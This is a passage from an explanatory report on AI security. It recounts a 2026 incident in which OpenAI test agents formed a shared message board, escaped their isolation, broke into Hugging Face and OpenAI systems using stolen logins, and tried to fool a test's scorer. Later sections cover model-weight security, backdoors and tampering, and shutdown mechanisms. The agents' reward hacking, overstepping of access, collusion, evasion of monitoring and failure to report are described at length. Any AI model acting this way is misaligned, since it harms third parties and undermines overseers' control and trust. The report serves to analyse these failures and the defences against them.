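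On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another run might have the file, and left a note in the store asking for it. The next day other agents found such notes and began to write their own. The agents didn't have to hack anything to do this, because OpenAI had given them all the same login for the store.

The notes grew into a message board, which an internal team noticed around 26 May. On 27 June, during an ExploitGym run, a security alert led staff to the board again, and they decided to let the run continue. The agents' traffic crashed the store on 4 July. Staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages, and let testing resume on 7 July.

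The agents got past their isolation and reached the public internet, first in late May and again from 8 July.

They found another way to leave notes in the new store. The main board began late on 8 July, and within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 more. By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test had used it.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The following afternoon, agents ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Within 13 hours they had administrator control over several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. About 700 agents took part.

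Many of the agents stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. OpenAI, which was a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company the next day to ask whether its data was safe.

OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, eight days after the first command ran at Hugging Face. It concerned OpenAI's own systems, where agents were breaking into research computers. Staff began stopping the test that day. On 20 July they found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and realized that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

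### Impossible tasks and an imaginary check

The models write out their reasoning before they act, and the investigators read that text to find their motives. Here, a motive means a purpose that an agent stated in its reasoning and that its actions served, regardless of what the agent felt, if anything.

No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. ExploitGym's creators think that 30 to 40 per cent are impossible to complete through the named weakness. According to OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the unsolved 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

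(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Within hours of the board's first message, agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool that check. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent that just submitted the flag would have passed.

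Some agents expected Hugging Face to hold logs of earlier tests, or even part of the scoring system. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the logs of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and look for their reasons, and most of the agents had several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or reach it | 97 |
| To find solutions or logs of other attempts | 89 |
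| To gain shared machines or logins | 66 |
| To look around for anything useful | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To restart the program it had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Learning about the scorer was the main reason for around 60 per cent, and finding solutions or logs for roughly 30 per cent. The investigators did not check the sorting in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's simpler account is that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

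If agents only look for answers, a developer can keep the answers off the internet as a precaution, but if they look for anything that might explain how the scorer works, many more systems become targets, including the developer's own.

Better-informed agents might never have attacked Hugging Face. They would have submitted the flags and passed, and OpenAI might have taken the scores as a sign of exceptional hacking skill.

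### Needing access and wanting power

The agents collected logins, machines and administrator control in order to pass a test. This is what we would expect if resources are useful for many different goals. A system that wanted power for its own sake would try to keep it even when it no longer helped with the task or got in the way.

The investigators' evidence suggests that the agents needed access. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen logins, some agents noted that the logins had stopped working, told the others and waited. Many agents risked or gave up their chance of passing so that others could learn something. In one experiment, an agent could find out what information the scorer gave away only by ending its run early. The agent had plenty of computing budget left, but it had already seen its flag and believed the scorer would reject it for that. It reasoned: "Our own utility maybe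 already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This fits Bostrom's view that survival is useful to an agent only as a means to its goals.

But two-thirds of the agents in the table were also interested in shared machines and logins generally, and one reasoned that general capabilities could be useful to its peers. A group that collects access in case its members need it later behaves much like a group that wants power, and the damage to Hugging Face was the same whichever kind of group the agents were.

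An agent taking a test no longer needs access once the test ends. Because the dental clinics' agent has a job that never finishes, it would always have a reason to keep one more login if it learned to solve problems in this way.

### How one agent's aim became everyone's

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, which it had concluded was impossible. In its first message, it asked for ideas. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and the first agent handed over its notes.

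The second agent divided the problem of fooling the scorer into projects and assigned them to other agents. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the second agent.

The attack on Hugging Face grew from a single request:

1. On 9 July PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had a login.
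2. Another agent took up the search and found logins the next day.
3. Early on 11 July the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal private files. A third agent repeated it and posted the method.
4. A fourth agent dropped its own project, raised the alarm and set up a place on the board for organizing the attack.
5. Hundreds more switched over. The share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

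The agents acted on messages they read, without any change to their weights. An assistant obeys a planted instruction in much the same way, but no attacker wrote these messages. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model working on similar problems, so an argument that persuaded one was likely to persuade others. OpenAI also trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and believes this habit carried over to the board. The investigators say agents may also have treated one another's requests as instructions.

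Agents often recognized that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another judged that the uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and that it should avoid them. It is the only agent the investigators describe as refusing altogether.

Other agents ruled out only certain actions. One had a key that could delete or restart running Hugging Face machines, and it continued the attack without using the key that way. Another got access to an email account and asked the board whether it should write to a dataset's owner to request permission. A fellow agent vetoed this as manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email was apparently the one that had first found the way into Hugging Face, so it seems to have considered tricking a person worse than breaking into a server.

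No agent told a human, though a search of all the logs found between three and six that considered it. One reasoned that reporting exposed logins wasn't its task, and others saw no easy way to report anything. Some raised their concerns on the board instead, as if the other agents were the right ones to tell.

The attack had some 700 participants, and the one refusal made no difference, unlike the soldiers' refusals in Moscow and Seoul. A superintelligent system might also run that many copies. An owner who relied on some of them to object would need those copies to reason differently from the rest and to have someone to tell.

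The board was also open to hijacking because, for most of its existence, agents could not confirm who had written a message. On 13 July one agent impersonated another by mistake, and some agents then began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys. An outsider who found the board before then could have posted assignments under a trusted name. Neither report describes anyone doing so.

### The causes OpenAI names

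According to OpenAI, the problem began in training, where the research model had earned rewards for results it reached by forbidden means. This was a form of the cheating that made other models more broadly harmful. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a specific timestamp on a test website, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took administrator control of its machine, changed the time that way, and was rewarded. OpenAI later searched the records of one training run and found that this kind of probing had become more common as the run went on.

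The research model rarely gave up, which made the problem worse. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to end up on the message board. Persistence is valuable when a task has a solution, but an agent that keeps working on an impossible task eventually has only dishonest options left.

The test also left out safeguards that customers' versions include, such as standing instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its normal product setup and system prompt could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the test.

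In an early comment in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, Oxford researcher Andrew Soltan argued that the incident happened only because OpenAI had switched off the safety guardrails. The missing guardrails help explain why nothing stopped the agents, but the training records better explain why they tried to break in.

OpenAI also accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Staff had seen the board in May and again in June, but on 5 July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not understand its significance. Erasing the board removed its messages but not the agents' habit of using one. The research model had been in training while the first board existed, and its agents built a new one within two days of the store's replacement. Cleaning the computers may not fix a learned behavior, because the cause can remain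 in the model's weights.

### What OpenAI changed

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. It has also announced wider changes, some of them still in progress:

- Research work gets less access to networks, and high-risk agents run behind two independent network barriers.
- An automated monitor reads agents' reasoning and actions and alerts staff. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.
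- Training discourages cheating more widely, and set thresholds tell staff when to intervene in a training run.
- A new procedure spells out who can order a stop.

According to OpenAI, the new monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company built the monitor after learning what this attack looked like. The outside investigators did not assess the changes.

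A later discovery weakens the case for relying on monitoring. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch monitoring off.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the public. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

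California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more than the company had disclosed publicly. If the figure is right, loss of control was not rare, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the attack as the product of a rare combination of events. The attack may still have been unusually serious.

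The number is hard to interpret without details of each case. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded more openness (Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

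OpenAI replies that it has cooperated with the state and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have also found their systems hacking into places they shouldn't. This supports OpenAI's complaint about being singled out, but makes it harder to argue that nobody could have expected such an attack.

### How much worse could it get?

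In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warned that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar misalignment could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under common control. The damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes the essay and adds that security experts doubt the scenario because the internet is very fragmented and a botnet of that size would need a lot of resources.

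The July attack supports part of the forecast, because the agents combined stolen logins with newly discovered weaknesses faster than either company responded. A lasting botnet would also need computing power that the developer can't switch off and an aim that outlasts a test. The July agents ran on OpenAI's machines, and so many of their runs had ended that activity on the board fell sharply before Hugging Face shut them out. The Toronto worm could rely on captured machines only because its model was small.

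Amodei's forecast has already affected how people interpret ordinary faults. After outages at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and other organizations in November, the US homeland security secretary said that a technology contact suspected superintelligence was the cause, although the secretary himself was 98 per cent certain that the outages weren't cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that the faults came from a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

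Some academics found the July attack less novel. In the Science Media Centre comments, Oliver Buckley of Loughborough University pointed out that security researchers find weaknesses every day. He was more interested in how the AI had treated the internet as just another obstacle to its goal. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London called the behaviour a long-documented way of gaming a test and blamed OpenAI for failing to contain it. He also noted that a warning about a model's "state-of-the-art" hacking serves as an advertisement too. In the University of Surrey's *OpenAI cyber incident highlights need for stronger AI safeguards* (2026), Daniel Gardham saw the incident as a turning point for cybersecurity but found no evidence of malicious intent.

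These views fit the motive the investigators later found, but they are less informative about what the agents achieved together. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones even long-running single agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, partly because some agents sacrificed their own runs.

The agents often cooperated clumsily. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead. Another found that somebody had changed shared files despite its request to leave them alone. By 13 July the group still had no general way to fool the scorer. The agents often tried to evade automated checks but rarely reasoned about hiding from people, which helped investigators reconstruct the attack.

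A more capable swarm would probably coordinate better and might conceal more. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether these agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, so the limits a few agents kept to in July are weak evidence about what a stronger system would refuse to do.

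## Protecting a model from theft and tampering

OpenAI could stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face because they ran on its own machines. But someone who steals a model's weights can run it elsewhere, where its maker's filters, monitors and off switch don't work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by the US research organization RAND, sets out an influential plan for preventing such thefts, drawing on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

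### Why the weights are the thing to guard

Training a leading model takes huge amounts of data and computing power, but running the finished model is cheap. The RAND (2024) report cites training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief who has the weights avoids the cost of training. The thief still needs chips and the model's architecture (the plan of how the weights fit together), but may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. A thief could also change the model's behaviour with little data, as the insecure-code experiment did with only 6,000 examples.

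Weights are also easier to guard than a model's other ingredients. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and most employees can work without access to them, by sending the model questions and receiving answers. An engineer can memorize an architecture, however, and much of the training data comes from the public internet. According to TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in 2025 that some training secrets worth 100 million dollars amount to a few lines of code, and that spies might be succeeding in stealing them.

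### Five attackers and five levels

Nevo and colleagues list 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including stolen passwords, bribery, a spy who applies for a job, and an armed break-in. Another is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of whatever it is plugged into. An attacker often needs only one of the 38 to work, so strong passwords don't help if an engineer has left a copy of the weights on a badly protected server.

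No company can defend equally well against everyone. The report therefore sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and sets a security level (SL) for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Rough size of the attack | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Login checks, access records, regular updates |
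| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or one employee with access | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, joint approval of sensitive steps |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
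| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion | A network cut off from the outside world, supervision of everyone who enters |

SL1 and SL2 are mostly measures that any careful technology company would take. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, although the report calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, the company assumes that an attacker already has some access, perhaps as an employee. Staff can reach the weights only through a narrow program that lets them use the model but makes the weights hard to copy. This also hinders an outsider who has stolen an employee's login.

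The company also needs several layers of defence that fail independently: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 30 per cent chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be:

- two layers: 0.3² = 9 per cent
- four layers: 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8 per cent
- eight layers: 0.3⁸ ≈ 0.007 per cent

These figures hold only if the layers really are independent. If one administrator's login opens all eight, the attacker needs only that login.

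### Making the file too slow to steal

A limit on outgoing data takes advantage of the size of the weights:

time to copy = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes. Over an office connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes. Suppose instead that the only way out carries 200 kilobytes a second, enough to send 1,000 researchers 50 tokens a second each. Copying the weights would then take nearly four months, even if the thief used the whole connection. A thief who used only a tenth of it to avoid notice would need more than three years.

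The same limit is much weaker for a public chatbot. If 100,000 customers are receiving text at once, about 20 megabytes must leave every second, and a thief could take the whole file in 28 hours. This helps explain why some experts in the RAND report thought such limits extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal work.

A limit on outgoing data does little to stop distillation, in which an attacker trains a new model on an existing model's answers instead of stealing its file. The copy is usually imperfect, but the attacker needs only the access a customer has.

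The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2. Opinions on the top two levels ranged from the view that SL3 would stop everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, and others saw no need. Most of the 38 kinds of attack have happened somewhere, but it is a matter of judgement which measures would stop which attackers.

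### Building the highest level

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought SL5 could not be reached with existing products. They said some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop, and doubted that companies would start without outside pressure. The think tank IFP has since published a proposal for a national sprint towards SL5.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has started on the parts that take longest, such as buildings and hardware. It published its first draft standard in March 2026, with contributions from security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI. The group wants an AI company to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with no outside connections. The machines that work directly with the weights are kept inside this network in "weight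 enclaves", each within a single building.

Only tested and signed programs may run in an enclave. A physical limit caps how much data can leave, and staff must carry anything larger out on encrypted storage devices. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption machines from different suppliers, so a fault in one doesn't expose it. The standard sorts staff into five tiers, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at higher tiers. Only staff with the top clearance may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and people there must work in pairs.

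The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the strongest states. Without secure links, a company might be unable to train one model across several sites. Current chips also offer too little protection. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely partly on a separate processor to keep other programs away from the weights, and commercial protection of this kind doesn't cover physical attacks on the hardware.

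Running a finished model securely is easier than developing one securely. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 buildings for running trained models and argues that engineers could build them today with proven technology. The buildings would use data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. Because they would also have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, the report recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials. They would be a poor fit for an agent that has to read the dental clinics' email and update their servers.

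Thiergart and colleagues also count misaligned or compromised AI models as insiders who might sabotage research or copy themselves out. The draft has no measures specifically for them, but many of its controls would help. A cap on outgoing data, for example, slows a model copying itself out as much as it slows a spy stealing it. The strongest attacker on the scale, though, is equivalent to 1,000 experts, while Amodei's imagined "country of geniuses" has perhaps 50 million. No level covers an attacker like that, and adding more of the same measures might not stop one.

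### What is known about the laboratories

AI companies reveal little about how well they protect their models' weights. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. These protections are closest to SL3 because they mainly target capable attackers without state backing. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects this to become rarer. A company that does this would fail even SL2 under the RAND scheme.

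Two prominent models had already leaked when the RAND report appeared. The weights of Meta's language model spread online in 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak of one of its models. Citing both leaks, the report states that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. A company can't get a file back once many people have copies of it.

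The July 2026 attack also reached OpenAI's own systems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), the agents got access to hundreds of stored secrets, which in computing usually means the passwords and keys that programs use to reach other systems. Access to secrets is not the same as taking weights, but a thief with the right key doesn't need to break the encryption on a weights file.

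No theft by a foreign state has been confirmed, but that is weak evidence that none has happened. Security officials told Nevo and colleagues that the great majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running intrusions go undetected for years. Amodei now wants the law to require strong protection for weights. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also calls for regular simulated attacks on AI companies and government help against the strongest attackers.

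### Changes that nobody notices

A thief can copy a model's weights without changing the original. An attacker might instead secretly alter the weights, perhaps without stealing anything, and the company would keep using the altered model. Security specialists use "confidentiality" for protection from theft, "integrity" for protection from unauthorized change, and "availability" for keeping a system running when people need it.

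Banerjee and Aarne argue that AI companies already have a good reason to protect availability, because customers leave when a service is down. The RAND report gives companies a framework for confidentiality but deliberately leaves out integrity. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework that sets out the threats, defines levels and recommends defences against secret changes. The SL5 draft partly fills this gap. It aims to protect integrity, among other things, and requires companies to screen outside data for planted material. But it is an early draft and covers only the highest level, so a company that wants moderate protection from tampering still has no scale to measure itself against.

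Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional scenario set in 2028, when AI agents write about 95 per cent of new code at the top US technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers study one company's data filters and fill public code sites with examples that will get past them. An agent trained on this data adds subtle security holes, but only to American software. By the time the company finds out, nine months later, every program updated in the meantime is suspect. The experiments on poisoned pretraining data suggest that such an attack would be harder than it sounds.

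They consider four kinds of attacker:

- States are the most likely, because they have the money, the skill and a reason to sabotage military systems.
- Insiders, including executives, are moderately likely. They know where the monitoring is weak, but risk prison.
- Terrorist groups are also moderately likely to try, but would probably manage only crude poisoning of public data.
- Misaligned AI agents might tamper with a successor's training to pass on their own aims. The authors think current models probably can't do this, but that models may soon be able to.

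Criminal gangs, a main concern at SL3, are not on this list. Banerjee and Aarne expect them to earn more from stealing weights or from ransomware than from planting a backdoor.

A company's defences begin with the computers and procedures used to build the model. More than one person should have to approve a change to the training data or the release of a model. The company should keep the data and logs in storage that nobody can overwrite, with copies in different places. It should also filter the data, record where it came from, and let each team know only its own part of the filtering process, so that a single insider can't design data to pass every filter.

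The company should also audit the model at every saved stage of training. Auditors should examine its internal workings as well as question it, since questioning alone revealed little in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. Because no audit can prove that a model hasn't been tampered with, the company should monitor what the model does in use and block harmful actions.

### Signing a weights file

A digital signature can prove that a file is the one its maker approved. Suppose the supplier of the dental clinics' agent wants them to be able to detect a swapped weights file:

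1. The supplier runs the file through a hash function, a formula that produces a checksum. This number serves as the file's fingerprint.
2. The supplier combines the fingerprint with a secret number, its private key, to produce a signature. It keeps the key in a guarded device and sends the clinics the file and the signature.
3. The clinics' computer calculates the fingerprint of the file it received. It then uses a matching public key, which anyone may know, to check the signature against that fingerprint.
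4. If they match, the computer loads the model. If not, it refuses and raises an alarm.

RSA, a widely used signature method, shows why a forger can't simply make a new signature. In a toy version, the supplier picks two secret prime numbers, 3 and 11. It publishes their product, 33, and a public key, 3. Its private key is 7, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. If the file's fingerprint is 4:

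signature = remainder of 4⁷ ÷ 33 = 16

check = remainder of 16³ ÷ 33 = 4

The check gives 4, which matches the fingerprint. If a thief swaps in a file whose fingerprint is 5, the check still gives 4, and the computer refuses to load the file. To sign the new file, the thief needs the private key, and working it out means finding the two primes that multiply to 33. That is easy for 33, but the products used in real RSA usually have more than 600 digits.

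A signature proves only that the file hasn't changed since someone signed it, so a model poisoned in training would still pass, as it would with a checksum. An insider with access to the private key could sign anything. The supplier can reduce that risk by requiring two people to approve each signature, and by logging who approved it and which tests the model had passed.

An attacker could also change the model after the check. The targeted bit flips described earlier alter weights in a chip's memory but leave the file on disk unchanged. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend repeating the check while a model is in use, ideally through a channel built into the hardware. They also worry that someone could swap the system prompt, which the clinics would have to sign and check separately.

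Signing is much harder during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no approved fingerprint to compare them with. A company could save a copy after each step, but for a 2-terabyte model trained for 100,000 steps, this would take 200,000 terabytes for the weights alone. Banerjee and Aarne say that nobody yet has a practical way to keep such complete records.

### Thompson's compiler and the model's successor

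In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler fault that inspection would miss. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. It is usually written in the language it translates, so an older version translates each new one.

Thompson's trick takes three steps. First, he changes the compiler so that whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret master password. Second, because anyone reading the compiler's code could spot that change, he makes the compiler recognize its own code and add both changes whenever it translates a new compiler. Finally, he translates this version once and deletes the changes from the written code. The compiler people use still adds the master password, and so does every later compiler made with it, but no one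 can find the changes by reading the code.

An existing AI model can help to build the next one by writing its training code, producing its training data or grading its answers. If the existing model is corrupted, it could use any of these jobs to pass on its fault. The successor's weights would still carry a valid signature, and the training code might look clean.

Training data can carry a fault that readers can't see. Banerjee and Aarne describe research on "subliminal learning", in which a model with some trait writes harmless-looking text unrelated to that trait. A second model trained on the text picks up the trait, but only if both models come from the same base model. A company that trains each model on text from a closely related model would meet that condition. Using another developer's model to write the text would prevent this, though it might introduce other faults.

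The danger grows as AI does more of the research. Thiergart and colleagues designed the SL5 draft mainly for companies close to fully automated AI research. A superintelligent system doing that work might hide a fault in its successor that no human could find. It would have a motive to do so if it wanted its current goals to survive, as Bostrom expects of most agents.

In 2005 the computer scientist David A. Wheeler described a test that partly solves the problem Thompson raised. Testers translate the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the resulting program to translate the same source code again. They compare the output, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler. If the two match and the second compiler hasn't been tampered with, the suspect compiler contains nothing that isn't in its source code.

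For AI models, the nearest equivalent is to repeat a training run and compare the weights. Ordinary training doesn't give exactly the same weights twice, so Banerjee and Aarne want methods that would. A repeat run could reveal tampering with the original, but it would cost about as much as the original. It would also reproduce any fault in the data, so the company would need people or models that had no part in making the data to check it.

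### The December 2026 cryptography statement

The security of a signature depends on the mathematics behind it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company's researchers had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. The two teams made their discoveries independently, while testing unreleased models. Because the flaws are mathematical, better code wouldn't remove them.

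The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. The new US "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, are unaffected because they use different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

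Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the methods affected, explained how they found the weaknesses, or said how much an attack would cost. They also have not said whether the weaknesses affect signatures, encryption or both, which matters for protecting weights.

If signatures are affected, someone who knew the weakness could sign a poisoned file as if they were its maker. The clinics' computer would accept it, along with forged updates to the software that checks signatures. The supplier could reduce the risk by signing its models again with a post-quantum method and keeping a list of approved fingerprints in storage that nobody can overwrite. The list works without signatures, as long as the hash function is sound and people can reach the list without trusting the network.

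A weakness in encryption would threaten the secrecy of the weights. A spy could copy an encrypted weights file today and decrypt it later, and changing the encryption next year would not protect that copy.

The announcement also gives thieves a new reason to want model weights, because somebody who stole the model behind such a discovery might be able to make it find the weakness again. The companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but haven't said how. They point out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research, so others may find the weakness without stealing anything.

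Any protection that relies on a mathematical assumption could fail against a system better at mathematics than the people guarding it. Post-quantum cryptography avoids the known weaknesses that quantum computers could exploit, but nobody has proved that it has no others. Disconnecting a cable or requiring two people to be present doesn't rely on such an assumption, though a capable system might still persuade the two people.

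### What protection costs

Strict security slows research. Conger reports in *Autonomous Threat* that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was tightening controls "at the cost of research velocity" until it had fixed the weaknesses. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply the five security levels to companies' training methods. They expect little disruption at the lowest two levels and noticeable limits on how people work at the third. They think the top two would probably reshape the whole organization, with restrictions on travel and communication. If only one company accepts these limits, it may fall behind its rivals, which is a strong argument for rules that apply to every company.

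Security also concentrates control. Cutting the number of people who can reach the weights from 2,000 to 20 gives a spy fewer people to bribe, but it also leaves fewer witnesses if an executive tries to plant a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that splitting up knowledge of the data filters leaves power with the few researchers who know the whole process. SL5 could also bring a government closer to the weights, because a company may need its help to vet staff. That would be dangerous if the head of government planned to misuse the model. Protecting against both outsiders and the people in charge requires limiting who can copy or change the weights without limiting who can inspect them. For example, an outside auditor could inspect the weights inside the enclave without being able to take a copy.

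None of these controls protects a model whose weights are public. Nevo and colleagues exclude such models because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. The Toronto worm ran on a free model that nobody had to steal. Public weights also help safety, because outside researchers can search them for backdoors, as in several of the experiments described earlier. A signature still helps people check that nobody has altered a public model they download, but it can't stop anyone from altering their own copy.

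## Stopping a system that has gone wrong

If a system turns against people despite its owner's precautions, it can often be switched off. OpenAI's staff ended the break-in to the company's research computers by stopping the test. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models by issuing export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Switching a system off is harder when essential services depend on it, when copies of it run on machines its owner doesn't control, or when it resists.

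### A system in its owner's data centre

Suppose the supplier of the dental clinics' agent runs it in a single data centre. Staff can end its programs, cancel its logins, disconnect the network and, as a last resort, cut the power. Stopping the agent without cancelling its logins may not be enough, because a program it has already started on another company's machine could keep running. Salesforce sells a tool called Agent Kill Switch that stops an agent and cancels its logins, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Salesforce says the shutdown works even if the agent tries to evade it, but an agent that is very good at breaking into computer systems would be harder to stop than most customers' software.

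Vox points out that Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so shutting down a leading model would take more than one switch. As long as one company controls all those machines, it can prepare by deciding in advance who will shut down which ones.

The harder part is noticing the problem in time. OpenAI's staff got their alert eight days after the agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server. Anthropic tested an automated monitor on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Axios reports that the monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only eight of them every time.

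OpenAI wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for staff. That would save time, but an attacker who learned how to set off such an alert could take the service down.

### A system that essential services depend on

Now suppose an agent runs a region's electricity grid and would not resist being switched off. The operators may still hesitate, because stopping it could cause a blackout. On average, stopping is the better choice when:

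chance that the agent is corrupted × damage it would do > cost of stopping it

If a corrupted agent would do $1 billion of damage and stopping it for a day would cost $50 million, the operators should stop it whenever the chance of corruption is above 5 per cent. In practice they would probably wait for more certainty, because they would be blamed if a false alarm led to a blackout.

Stopping an AI agent also costs more as people forget how to do its work. If nobody can run the grid by hand, stopping the agent might cost 500 million dollars, and the operators would need to be 50 per cent sure that something was wrong before they stopped it. A corrupted system could then keep running for a long time without doing anything to protect itself. Owners can lower the cost by keeping a simpler program ready to take over and by practising the switch. They can also slow the system down or remove some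 of its permissions while they investigate.

Knight Capital's staff increased the firm's losses by removing new software in a hurry, which is a reason to rehearse shutdowns.

### Copies on other people's machines

A system's owner can't switch off a copy that runs on somebody else's computer. The Toronto worm made such copies in the laboratory, though fewer computers could run a superintelligent system because of its size. People would still have to find every copy and get each machine's owner to cooperate.

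In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid licence. Authorities could then disable a copy of an AI system without knowing where it was, by refusing to renew the licences for its chips. According to Axios, versions of this technology exist, but engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and countries would have to agree to build them into all the most advanced chips. Chips already sold would be unaffected. Whoever issued the licences could also disable the chips of rivals or critics, so the issuers would need oversight.

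### The off-switch game

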